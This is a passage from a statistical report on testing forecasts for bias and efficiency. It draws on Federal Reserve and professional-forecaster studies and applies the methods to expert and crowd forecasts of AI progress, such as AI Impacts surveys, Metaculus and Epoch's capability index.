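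A p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence of bias when it is one of many. Sinclair and colleagues tested the Federal Reserve's forecasts of ten components of GDP in six ways each, at the 10 percent level. At least one test indicated bias for six of the ten components in the current quarter, and for nine in the next. If the six tests were independent, an unbiased forecast would fail at least one of them 47 percent of the time, so nearly five of the ten components would be expected to fail by chance. The total number of low p-values is stronger evidence of bias. With GDP itself included, the study reports 66 p-values for each horizon, of which about 7 should fall below 0.10 by chance. By a count made for this report, 21 did for the current quarter and 28 for the next. The Fed's forecasts almost certainly had some systematic faults, but it is much less clear which components had them.

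To test strong efficiency, we must choose what the forecasters could have known. Behrens and colleagues used random forests to look for links between economic data available to four German research institutes and the institutes' errors on growth and inflation. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it can find nonlinear links. They then measured the Mahalanobis distance between predicted and actual errors and compared it with the distances expected if the data held no useful information. They rejected joint efficiency in several cases, and the results varied by institute. An AI version might use spending on computing or the scores of recently released models, but with only a few survey rounds, such a flexible method would find many spurious links.

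### Comparing average forecasts with average outcomes

Sinclair and colleagues also use the Mahalanobis distance in a second way. They average the forecast vectors over all quarters, average the outcome vectors too, and measure the distance between the two averages:

D² = (F̄ − Ā)′W(F̄ − Ā).

W is the inverse of the pooled covariance matrix of forecasts and outcomes. For n rounds and p indicators, they convert D² into a test statistic,

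D² × n(2n − p − 1) / (4(n − 1)p),

and compare it with an F distribution with p and 2n − p − 1 degrees of freedom. A large value would be evidence that forecasts and outcomes have different means. For growth, unemployment and inflation together, D² was 0.013 in the current quarter (p = 0.78) and 0.002 in the next (p = 0.985).

This is a test of bias, although the study presents it as a test of accuracy and concludes that the forecasts gave a good understanding of the state of the economy. Errors in opposite directions cancel before the distance is calculated, so a panel that is 20 points too high in half its rounds and 20 points too low in the other half has a D² of zero. The survey's results also suggest that the distance doesn't measure accuracy, because it is smaller for the next quarter, which is harder to forecast.

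As a test of bias it also has a weakness. It treats forecasts and outcomes as two unrelated samples, as if they were the heights of people in two towns. In fact each forecast belongs with one outcome, and good forecasts move up and down with the outcomes. A paired test, based on Hotelling's T², uses this information by working with the errors:

T² = n ē′S⁻¹ē.

Here ē is the vector of average errors and S is the covariance matrix of the errors. If the rounds are independent and the errors are normal, T² multiplied by (n − p)/((n − 1)p) follows an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom. For a single indicator, T² is the square of the Holden–Peel t-statistic.

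The choice between a paired and an unpaired test matters most for indicators with strong trends. In a hypothetical example, an index rises by 15 points a year for ten years, and a panel underestimates it by 5 points on average, with an error standard deviation of 3 points. The forecasts and outcomes each have a standard deviation of about 45 points, nearly all of it from the trend. The unpaired test divides the 5-point gap by a standard error of 20, giving a t-statistic of 0.25. The paired test divides it by a standard error of 0.95, giving 5.3. The unpaired test therefore has almost no chance of detecting the panel's bias.

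This probably explains why, in the American results, the Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected unbiasedness for forecasts of current-quarter unemployment (p = 0.03) while the joint distance was far from significant. The average forecast was 6.24 percent and the average outcome 6.20 percent. That gap, 0.03 points before rounding, is tiny compared with how much unemployment varied over four decades, but not compared with the errors people make when forecasting a quarter already under way. One could defend the unpaired distance as a measure of whether a bias is large enough to matter, but its p-value doesn't show that either.

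The unpaired test can be calculated with fewer rounds, but it may then detect only very large biases. For the ten GDP components in recessions, Sinclair and colleagues report a D² of 6.6 for next-quarter forecasts, with a p-value of 0.78. The test statistic implies that the sample had only seven quarters, so D² would have had to exceed 100 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

### How many rounds a test needs

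The sample sizes below are new calculations from standard formulas.

A vector autoregression with p indicators has p constants and p² lag coefficients. Three indicators need 12 coefficients in total, and the seven numerical indicators in AI Digest's 2025 survey would need 56, or eight per equation. Nine rounds provide eight pairs of consecutive errors, so the equations would fit any errors perfectly. A tenth round would give each equation one more observation than it has coefficients. If AI Digest asked the same questions every year, it would have ten rounds of outcomes at the end of 2034.

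The paired test needs more rounds than indicators, preferably many more. With seven indicators and eight rounds, the average errors would need a Mahalanobis distance of about 38 from zero to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 20 rounds, a distance of 1.2 would be enough.

Testing one indicator for a nonzero average error is much less demanding, but it still takes a long record. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the power of a test, and they commonly aim for 80 percent. If the true bias is δ standard deviations of the error and the significance level is 5 percent, the number of independent rounds required is about

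n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / δ)².

Detecting a bias of half a standard deviation requires 32 rounds, or 34 after allowing for the need to estimate the standard deviation. Detecting a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation requires 126. No AI survey has repeated its questions nearly that many times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has held more waves than that, but it rarely repeats a question. Adding respondents would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same outcomes.

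Evaluators can try to compensate for having too few rounds by pooling indicators. If four indicators have the same bias, in units of their own standard deviations, each round provides four measurements of it. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, those four measurements carry only as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3 independent ones. This lowers the requirement from 32 rounds to about 25. Adding more indicators with the same correlation would not lower it below 22.

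Holding the survey more often doesn't help much either. If a panel gives one-year forecasts every quarter, two consecutive forecasts share nine of their twelve months, and any surprise in those months affects both errors. If surprises in different quarters are independent and equally large, errors one, two and three quarters apart have correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance of the average error is then about four times what it would be for the same number of independent rounds. The evaluator therefore needs about 126 quarterly rounds, which take 31 years, roughly as long as the annual survey needs.

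Overlap also makes own lags harder to interpret. Hendry and Martinez show that even optimal forecasts have correlated errors when they look more than one period ahead. Professional forecasters who predict next quarter's unemployment don't yet know how wrong their forecast for the current quarter is, so they can't learn from that error. In Sinclair and colleagues' study, the own lags for next-quarter unemployment and inflation are significant (p < 0.001), but some correlation would exist even if the forecasters were fully efficient. A fair test would include only errors that the panel knew when it made its forecasts.

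Using three-month forecasts made every quarter would remove the overlap. But if the bias comes from a mistaken belief about the yearly rate of progress, it shrinks to a quarter of its size over three months, while the standard deviation of independent surprises shrinks only to half. A bias of half a standard deviation over a year therefore becomes a quarter of a standard deviation over three months, and detecting it again requires 126 quarterly rounds. For this kind of bias, the amount of evidence depends on how many years the record covers, whatever the survey schedule.

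### When a one-sided forecast is rational

Some forecasters have good reason to lean in one direction. Suppose an official is preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and underestimating capability by a point does three times as much harm as overestimating it by a point. Raising her forecast by a point reduces the harm by 3 units if the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 unit if the outcome is lower. She should keep raising it until the outcome is three times as likely to be lower as higher, which puts her forecast at the 75th percentile of her distribution. If her beliefs are correct and the distribution is normal, her errors will average −0.67 standard deviations. A Holden–Peel test would probably detect this bias within 20 rounds, even though her forecasts are right for her purpose.

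The opposite bias is just as easy to explain. An academic who is more afraid of looking gullible than stodgy would forecast too little progress, so a persistent underestimate does not prove that a panel misunderstands AI.

Economists have tried to infer from forecasters' errors which kinds of error they most want to avoid. Sinclair and colleagues describe a method by Ivana Komunjer and Michael Owyang that uses errors on several variables to derive the weights of a forecaster's utility function. Komunjer, Owyang and two co-authors applied it to the Federal Reserve's forecasts of inflation, unemployment and growth to see whether any plausible set of preferences would make the forecasts rational.

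Different penalties for overestimates and underestimates can always explain a panel's average error if the ratio between the penalties is unknown. For example, if outcomes exceed the panel's forecasts three quarters of the time, penalizing overestimates three times as heavily as underestimates of the same size fully explains that pattern. This explanation becomes testable only when it must also fit other evidence.

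One test is whether past errors predict new ones. In this example, the relative losses from overestimating and underestimating are fixed, so outcomes should exceed the forecasts equally often after either kind of error. If they exceed the forecasts 50 percent of the time after an overestimate and 90 percent after an underestimate, the panel is learning too slowly, and no fixed ratio of losses can explain the difference.

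Comparing forecasts at different horizons is another way to test whether a bias is deliberate or comes from a wrong belief about the rate of progress. A deliberate bias should grow in proportion to the forecaster's uncertainty, which doubles between three months and a year if surprises are independent. An error caused by a wrong belief about the rate should quadruple, because the horizon is four times as long.

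Survey organizers could also collect more direct evidence. A forecaster who shades her point forecast has no reason to shade her percentiles if a proper scoring rule determines her reward. Organizers could also randomly assign some respondents to a payment rule that penalizes underestimates more heavily, and measure how much their answers change. Reputational incentives are harder to remove, because a forecaster who expects others to read her probabilities may shade those too.

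For many readers, it doesn't matter whether a bias comes from mistaken judgment or from forecasters shading their answers. AI Digest asked for medians, and a shaded answer is not a median, even if the forecaster had good reason to shade it. Someone planning around the forecast needs to correct it in either case. The cause matters when deciding whether to train forecasters better or to change what they are rewarded for.

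### Tests that use revisions

Forecasts of general AI can't be compared with outcomes yet, but people revise them. In the 1980s the economist William Nordhaus pointed out that successive forecasts of the same event provide a test of their own. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year should move it now. If R is the change between two successive forecasts, the test is

Rₜ = a + bRₜ₋₁ + u,

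with a = 0 and b = 0 for an efficient forecaster. A positive b means that changes tend to continue in the same direction, as if news reached the forecast slowly. The test has an obvious blind spot. Someone who answers "2060" every year makes no revisions at all and passes, whatever she has ignored.

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko instead regress the eventual error on the latest revision:

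A − Fₜ = a + b(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + u.

A positive b means that the revision was too small. Unlike Nordhaus's test, this one requires known outcomes, so we can't yet apply it to forecasts of when general AI will arrive. It also helps explain why a panel's average may move slowly. If a share λ of the panel repeats its old forecast and the rest update correctly, b equals λ/(1 − λ). If a third of the panel doesn't update, for example, b is 0.5, even though everyone else updated correctly.

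AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the years by which the researchers saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the source for the 2022 and 2023 figures on the full automation of all occupations, and Portfolio is the source for 2024.

| Survey round | HLMI | Change | All occupations automatable |
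|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | | |
| 2022 | 2059 | −2 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | −12 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | −5 | 2098 |

All three HLMI revisions are towards earlier dates, by 6.3 years on average. A t-test of whether the average revision is zero gives a p-value of 0.17 (a new calculation). If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. Three revisions give only two consecutive pairs, and two points always fit a line exactly, so they can't provide a confident estimate of b. The dates for automating all occupations also moved earlier. They came from different respondents, but in the same survey rounds and after the same news about AI, so they are hardly an independent test.

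The revisions are uncertain. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that a survey's forecast date depends on judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each answer and combine the curves. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method and got 2058 instead of 2061. This three-year difference is larger than the revision between 2016 and 2022.

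AI Impacts also changed whom it surveyed, recruiting authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six publication venues in 2023, the round with the largest revision. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited in 2024 responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, but the survey team, according to Portfolio, thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented. Changes in who responds could therefore move the forecast date in either direction.

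Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by asking some of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, but it was in the opposite direction to all three revisions in the table. A separate sample of researchers, who answered a slightly different question, gave 2060. Meanwhile, the expected date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2059 to 2034. Researchers now expected some narrow tasks much sooner, but not general AI, and the date for HLMI fell sharply only in the 2023 survey. A cross-lag in revisions, where news about one indicator affects forecasts of another years later, would produce this pattern. One episode cannot establish such a lag, particularly as the 2019 survey also changed the wording of other questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey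 on Progress in AI* (2022).

Metaculus forecasts change continuously, so they should allow a better test. The dates below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* and Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. "Weakly general" AI must pass several tests at roughly a graduate's level. The stronger version must also handle tasks such as assembling a car.

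| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| About July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |

Until 2023 each revision moved the dates earlier, but the next moved both later. A forecaster who concluded in 2023 that Metaculus always revises towards earlier dates would have been wrong about the next change. The Decoder reported on the forecast because it had moved so far, so the table is not a fair sample of revisions. An evaluator would need values at regular intervals from Metaculus's full history. The early figures also come from a much smaller crowd, which grew from about 20 forecasters to 747 by 2023.

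Forecast dates can move later in a way that is both predictable and rational, because surveys ask when general AI will arrive only while it hasn't, and each year without it is evidence that it will come later. For example, a forecaster who always sees a 5 percent chance of arrival in the coming year has a median date 13.5 years away, and that date moves back by a year every year. The forecast date for weakly general AI was about 30 months away in July 2023 and 32 months away in February 2025, so the later date may reflect little more than the passing of time. By the same reasoning, the steady move towards earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys is slightly more surprising than the p-value of 0.17 suggests.

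Repeatedly asking the same people for the probability that general AI will exist by a fixed year, such as 2040, would solve most of these problems. An efficient forecaster's probability should have no predictable trend, apart from a small downward drift while the event has not happened. AI Impacts comes close, since it asks some respondents for probabilities instead of dates. But in 2016 it asked about 10, 20 and 40 years from the time of answering, and it kept almost all of the questions in 2022. "In 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2042 in the second, so the answers describe different events.

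## Bias in fast and slow periods

From 1969 to 2011, forecasts of next-quarter US growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters were too high by an average of only 0.03 percentage points. But on average, growth was 2.49 points lower than forecast in the 34 quarters of recession and 0.59 points higher in the other 135 quarters. The recession errors were about four times as large, but there were about four times as many quarters of expansion, so the errors almost cancelled out.

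This is state-dependent bias, meaning bias whose size or sign differs between periods. A panel forecasting AI progress could have the same problem. If it expected too little progress when AI was advancing quickly and too much when AI was advancing slowly, its average error could be close to zero.

### Recessions and expansions

Sinclair and colleagues point to earlier studies in which forecasters overestimated growth during slowdowns and underestimated it during booms. Forecasters also underestimated inflation when it was rising and overestimated it when it was falling. To look for such patterns, the researchers add a period dummy to the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression:

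A = b0 + b1F + b2D + e.

The dummy D (unrelated to the distance D²) is 1 for a quarter with at least one month of recession and 0 otherwise. The recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization whose dates economists treat as official. Unbiasedness now also requires b2 = 0. If we fix b1 at 1, b0 is the average error in expansions, and b2 is the average error in recessions minus the average error in expansions. For next-quarter growth, b0 is +0.59 and b2 is about −3.1.

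The table shows the p-values that Sinclair and colleagues report for the survey's three indicators, with and without the dummy.

| Indicator | Current quarter, without D | Current quarter, with D | Next quarter, without D | Next quarter, with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.043 | 0.003 | 0.986 | <0.001 |
| Unemployment | 0.030 | <0.001 | 0.151 | <0.001 |
| Inflation | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.537 | 0.004 |

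For the next quarter, none of the three indicators shows significant bias without the dummy, but all three do when it is included. The researchers also added the dummy to their vector autoregression, where it was significant for every indicator in both quarters.

For the joint test, they split the sample and compared the average forecast vector with the average outcome vector in each part. These are the averages for the next quarter, in percent:

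| Period | Indicator | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recessions | Growth | 0.87 | −1.62 | −2.49 |
| | Unemployment | 6.03 | 6.39 | +0.36 |
| | Inflation | 4.77 | 5.59 | +0.82 |
| Expansions | Growth | 3.11 | 3.70 | +0.59 |
| | Unemployment | 6.32 | 6.18 | −0.14 |
| | Inflation | 3.52 | 3.41 | −0.11 |

All three errors change sign between recessions and expansions. The joint test detects no bias in the full sample (p = 0.985), clear bias in recessions (p = 0.010) and weak evidence of bias in expansions (p = 0.096). The forecasters on average expected the economy to grow slightly even in quarters that turned out to be recessions.

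Forecasts for the current quarter were better. In recessions they averaged −0.82 percent, about half the actual decline, and the joint test shows no significant bias in recessions (p = 0.75) or expansions (p = 0.13). Because the dummy is significant, Sinclair and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forecasters do not know the state of the business cycle when they forecast.

The 34 recession quarters come from only seven recessions. Forecasters who misjudge a recession in one quarter are likely to misjudge it in the next, so the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.010 suggests.

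The Federal Reserve's forecasts of the same indicators don't show the pattern as clearly. For the next quarter, Sinclair and colleagues report average recession growth of −1.72 percent and an average forecast of −0.27 percent. The joint p-value is 0.42 in recessions and 0.43 in expansions. The difference comes from the Fed's smaller average miss, not its smaller sample. The published test statistics imply that the sample has 27 recession quarters, but with 34 quarters and the same distance, the result would still be far from significant. However, the Fed data end in 2005 and exclude the 2007–09 recession, so the comparison can't show that the Fed was better at forecasting recessions.

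### Dating fast and slow periods in AI

An evaluator has to choose a rule for setting D, because no official body decides when AI progress is fast or slow. The obvious options are to base the rule on a break in a capability trend, the release of an important model, or growth in computing power.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from December 2021 to December 2025. The researchers fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 models that set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the break between them. In the best fit, the break falls on April 8, 2024, and growth rises from 8.3 points a year before it to 15.5 after it, an increase of 85 percent, which Epoch rounds to 90 in its headline.

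The date of the break is uncertain. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90 percent interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so a survey round during those 17 months could belong to either period. The interval for the ratio between the two growth rates ran from 1.3 to 3.1.

Epoch AI has since published an estimate based on data from September 1, 2026. It uses the release of OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024 as the dividing line. These were the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

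In this estimate, the trend line for reasoning models starts about 4.7 points above the other line on the day of the release, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who knew the new growth rate in advance but did not expect this jump would have been too low by 4.7 points once, and about right after that. A single dummy variable for the whole fast period would spread this one miss over every later survey round.

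The choice of rule matters most for 2024. According to Epoch's scores, the record rose by 3.8 points from the start of the year until the release of o1-mini in September, and by 12.7 points in the remaining three and a half months. Most of 2024 counts as fast if the dividing line is April but as slow if it is September, although three quarters of the year's gain came after the September release.

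Computing power is an attractive basis for a rule because companies plan it in advance, so it does not depend on the scores that the panel is forecasting. Epoch estimates the computation used to train some models. By this report's calculation from those estimates, training computation grew about 4.5-fold a year between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and about 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. With GPT-5 as the endpoint instead of Grok 4, growth after GPT-4 was only 1.6-fold a year. Under a compute rule, progress would therefore appear to slow or stay about the same, whereas the ECI shows it speeding up. But the estimates are rough, with a tenfold range for GPT-5, and they leave out the computation that reasoning models do while answering.

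Measured by revenue, the acceleration starts at yet another date. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share increases, even if neither company's growth speeds up.

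There may be no break between the slow and fast periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fitted these three best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well. If progress accelerated gradually, any dividing date is arbitrary, and it would be better to replace D with a continuous measure, such as the previous year's gain.

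The size of the acceleration also depends on the ECI's scale, and a different but equally defensible scale could make it larger or smaller. The forum post *General capability* compares the scale to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of an ECI point also depends on the assumptions behind the index.

September 2024 seems the best dividing line for forecasts of capability, because anyone could observe the release when it happened. Calling it the start of a new period still requires hindsight, so an evaluator should repeat the test with April as the dividing line.

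### The forecaster's dilemma

A more basic objection is that labelling periods by what happened in them can make a good forecaster look biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the ECI is equally likely to gain 8 or 15 points next year. She forecasts the average, 11.5 points, and will be wrong by 3.5 points in either case. She could do better only by knowing in advance which kind of year was coming. If she is in this position every year, an evaluator who sorts the years by outcome will find an average error of +3.5 in fast years and −3.5 in slow ones. With b1 fixed at 1, the regression gives b0 = −3.5 and b2 = +7, and after enough years the apparent bias will be highly significant.

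Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe how people tend to judge forecasts only after something extreme has happened, which makes a forecaster who always predicts a catastrophe look best. For example, in 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though the scientists were later acquitted.

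The researchers use a simulation to show how badly this can distort a comparison. In the simulation, a third of the variance in outcomes is predictable. A perfect forecaster predicts that part exactly, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the same forecast. Over all cases, their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96. But if the evaluator looks only at the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist appears better, with an error of 1.61 compared with the perfect forecaster's 2.12. This effect disappears when outcomes are easy enough to predict.

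*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives a simpler example. If a shop sells none of an item on a given day, the forecast for that item was certainly too high, because nobody forecasts negative sales. Similarly, if the record on an AI benchmark doesn't rise in a given year, any forecast that allowed for some progress was too high, however good the forecaster's judgement.

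Tichy and Lerch et al. recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. For example, an evaluator could take all the years in which a panel forecast a gain of about 12 points and check whether the actual gains averaged 12.

The ordinary Mincer–Zarnowitz regression is a version of this check, since it estimates what outcomes tend to follow a given forecast. Next-quarter growth forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters pass it easily. They fail only when the evaluator adds recession dates that nobody knew at the time, which is what we would expect if the forecasters' only limitation was that they could not know the future.

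Even the size of the errors is compatible with good forecasting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that growth is always −1.62 percent in recessions and 3.70 percent in expansions. A forecaster sees a 65 percent chance of recession in one of every four quarters and a 5 percent chance in the others, and these probabilities are exactly right. Her growth forecasts would be too high by an average of 2.5 percentage points in recessions and too low by an average of 0.6 in expansions, almost the same as the survey's errors.

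This doesn't show that the real forecasters were so well calibrated. In the vector autoregression, past errors on unemployment and inflation helped predict errors in next-quarter growth forecasts (p < 0.001), though forecasters hadn't yet seen all of those past errors. The evidence of a real fault is stronger for current-quarter forecasts, since those for growth and unemployment fail the regression test even without the recession dummy.

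Sinclair and colleagues recognize that the NBER's dates were not available in real time. They defend using the dates by saying that their study looks back to see whether forecasters fully incorporated data about recessions. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe the errors. A government that wants to know how far off a panel is likely to be when AI progress is fast needs the +3.5 in the example, even if the forecaster did nothing wrong. But the defence doesn't justify calling the error irrational, and an evaluator can't tell from b2 alone whether to ask the panel to change its forecasts.

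An evaluator who cares most about fast progress can give it more weight without selecting only the fast years. Lerch and colleagues discuss a version of the continuous ranked probability score that counts only part of the scale, for example gains above 11.5 points, and this version still penalizes false alarms. The forecaster who gives equal chances to gains of 8 and 15 points scores 0.875 in both fast and slow years, where lower is better. An alarmist who is certain of 15 scores 0 in fast years, when the gain is 15, but 3.5 in slow years, when it is 8. Over an equal number of fast and slow years, the alarmist averages 1.75, twice the first forecaster's score.

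### Period rules based on what forecasters knew

Another way to avoid the dilemma is to label periods using only information available when the panel made its forecasts. A label such as "the year after a fast year" can't favour a forecaster for guessing the outcome, because everyone already knows whether the previous year was fast.

Suppose that the ECI gains either 8 or 15 points every year, and that each year has an 80 percent chance of matching the one before. One forecaster uses the correct probabilities, so she forecasts 13.6 points after a fast year and 9.4 after a slow one. A second always forecasts 11.5. A third assumes that last year's gain will repeat.

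| Forecaster | Average error in fast years | Average error after a fast year | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | +2.2 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Always 11.5 | +3.5 | +2.1 | 12.3 |
| Repeats last year | +1.4 | −1.4 | 9.8 |

(The errors in slow years, and after slow years, have the same sizes and opposite signs.)

If the evaluator classifies periods as fast or slow by the outcome being forecast, the forecaster who repeats last year's gain looks least biased, even though the one with the correct probabilities has the smallest squared error. If the evaluator classifies them by the previous year's progress instead, only the forecaster with the correct probabilities is unbiased. This method also distinguishes the other two forecasters, because one adjusts too little to recent progress and the other too much.

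Under a simple rule of this kind for AI, a survey round would count as fast if the best ECI score had risen by more than 11.5 points over the previous twelve months. Even this rule can be awkward to apply. When AI Digest's 2025 survey opened in November 2024, the record was about 10 points higher than a year earlier, so the period was slow. By the time the survey closed in January, OpenAI had released o1 and the twelve-month gain was 16.5 points, so the period was fast. An evaluator could classify each response by its date, but many surveys don't publish response dates. The 2026 edition closed after a twelve-month gain of 12.4 points, just above the threshold.

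These figures use Epoch's scores from September 2026, which the respondents could not have seen. Revisions to these scores seem small so far. The estimate for o1, for example, moved from 142.3 to 142.7 between two editions. But Epoch can also change the benchmarks or methods behind the index, so survey organizers should save a copy of it when a round opens.

A more flexible rule could adapt the cross-validation in Epoch's report on acceleration. Epoch fitted each candidate curve to the data up to a certain date, tested its predictions on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. An evaluator could fit the curves to the data available on the day a survey opened and call the period fast if a line with a recent acceleration fitted better than a single straight line. Because there are so few record-setting models, this rule would probably recognize a new period only after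 several more releases. This delay is appropriate if the question is what a careful panel could have known.

Even when a period is labelled fast or slow in advance, the label doesn't show what the panel should have concluded from it. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that METR's time horizon was growing about 10-fold a year, up from about 3-fold before 2024. But it predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because by then the training method behind the acceleration would take up a sizable share of computing budgets. A panel that forecast slower progress for this reason might be wrong, but we couldn't say that it had ignored the recent trend.

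### Rolling tests

Economists can also look for changes in bias without labelling any period in advance. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a test that compares two forecasters over a moving window of rounds instead of the whole record. Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan extended the idea to bias and efficiency. In its simplest form, the test calculates the average error in each window of m rounds and divides it by its standard error:

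tᵣ = ēᵣ / (sᵣ/√m),

where ēᵣ and sᵣ are the average and standard deviation of the errors in the window that ends with round r. The evaluator then takes the largest of these values, ignoring the sign.

Panel C from the previous section had errors of −4, −5, −3, +3, +5 and +4, which average zero. The averages over a moving window of three rounds are −4, −1.7, +1.7 and +4, which clearly show the change from overestimates to underestimates.

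Checking many windows makes a false alarm more likely, so the threshold has to be higher. When the window covers about 30 percent of the record, the largest test statistic has to reach about 3, compared with 1.96 for a single test in a large sample.

Because the threshold is higher, detecting a bias of one standard deviation within a window requires about ((3 + 0.84)/1)² ≈ 15 rounds in that window, by the sample-size formula from the previous section. If the window is 30 percent of the record, the whole record needs about 50 rounds. A fixed test of the same bias over the whole record needs only about eight rounds. Panel C's six rounds are far too few for the threshold to be reliable.

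Rolling tests are also unsuited to short, recurring periods. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a window of 30 percent of the sample would cover almost 13 years, while the longest recession overlapped only seven quarters. Every window would mix recessions with expansions, and much of the bias would cancel out again. AI progress may suit these tests better because its apparent change of pace has lasted for years, but an annual survey would take half a century to produce the 50 rounds needed.

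A rolling test also can't distinguish a panel that learns too slowly from one that was sensibly cautious after a rare change. A forecaster who had seen years of growth at 8 points a year had good reason to wait for more evidence before forecasting 15, and while she waited her errors would all be positive. If such changes were frequent, an evaluator could learn how quickly good forecasters should adapt, but the ECI record so far has only one.

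### One change of pace, and much else that changed

The American data include seven recessions, so evaluators can observe several switches between periods, and the survey questions stay broadly the same throughout. AI forecasts cover at most one clear switch, around 2024, so a dummy for the fast period is the same as a dummy for "after 2024" and also captures the effects of everything else that changed around then.

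| Forecasts | Made | Horizon of scored AI questions | Panel | AI indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) | Before the switch | About two to three years | Experts and superforecasters | Three benchmarks and an olympiad gold |
| AI Digest 2025 | After | About one year | Self-selected respondents | Five other benchmarks, risk levels, revenue, public concern |
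| AI Digest 2026 | After | About one year | Self-selected respondents | Benchmarks, ECI, METR's time horizon, revenue, public opinion |

The most serious problem arises when forecast horizons differ between the slow and fast periods. Suppose the average error is +6 points for two-year forecasts from the slow period and +5 points for one-year forecasts from the fast period. One explanation is that forecasts are 3 points too low for every year they look ahead, and that fast progress adds 2 points to the error. Another is that the horizon makes no difference and fast progress lowers the error by 1 point. Both explanations fit these averages exactly, so no regression can distinguish them. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs forecasts at both horizons in at least one of the periods.

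Longer forecasts can also span both periods. The XPT's participants made their forecasts in 2022, and the questions resolved in 2024 and 2025. A participant who correctly estimated the old growth rate of 8.3 ECI points a year and expected it to continue would have been about right for the start of 2024 but about 9 points too low for mid-2025. An evaluator could set D to the number of years of the forecast that fell in the fast period, instead of to 0 or 1.

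Differences between panels can also hide state-dependent bias. Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey mostly expected very capable AI within 15 years, while the XPT's superforecasters were much more cautious. Even if each group would have underestimated progress by more in a fast period than in a slow one, the later respondents' optimism could make the average error look the same in both periods.

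The indicators create a similar problem because surveys replace benchmarks as models master them. When scores are already near a benchmark's maximum, a forecast cannot be too low by much. The 2025 panel forecast 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified, so its error could not have exceeded +12 points however fast AI progressed. Forecasts for a newer test with low scores can be too low by much more.

AI Digest's 2025 and 2026 surveys avoid some of these difficulties because both have forecast horizons of about a year, similar recruitment methods and some of the same questions. But with the 2024 dividing line, D is 1 for both, so an evaluator can't estimate b2 from them until the organizers repeat the survey in a slow period.

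## What AI forecasts got wrong between 2016 and 2026

No expert panel on AI has repeated its questions often enough for these tests, so the record consists of separate exercises with different people, horizons and indicators. The table lists the main ones by forecast date. "Too low" means the outcome exceeded the forecast.

| Made | Panel | Horizon | Indicators | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
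| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers (AI Impacts) | 5.5 years | 32 tasks | Brier score 0.21 | Too low for text and coding, too high for games and robotics |
| 2019 onwards | Metaculus users | Up to about 2 years | 69 questions | Average log score 0.70 (higher is better) | Too low for benchmarks, too high for computing and paper counts |
| 2021 | Forecasters on the site Hypermind | 1 year | 4 benchmarks | MATH: 13% forecast, 50% scored | Three too low, one too high |
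| 2022 | XPT experts and superforecasters | 2–3 years | 3 benchmarks, olympiad gold | Average probability of the outcomes: 24.6% and 9.7% | Too low |
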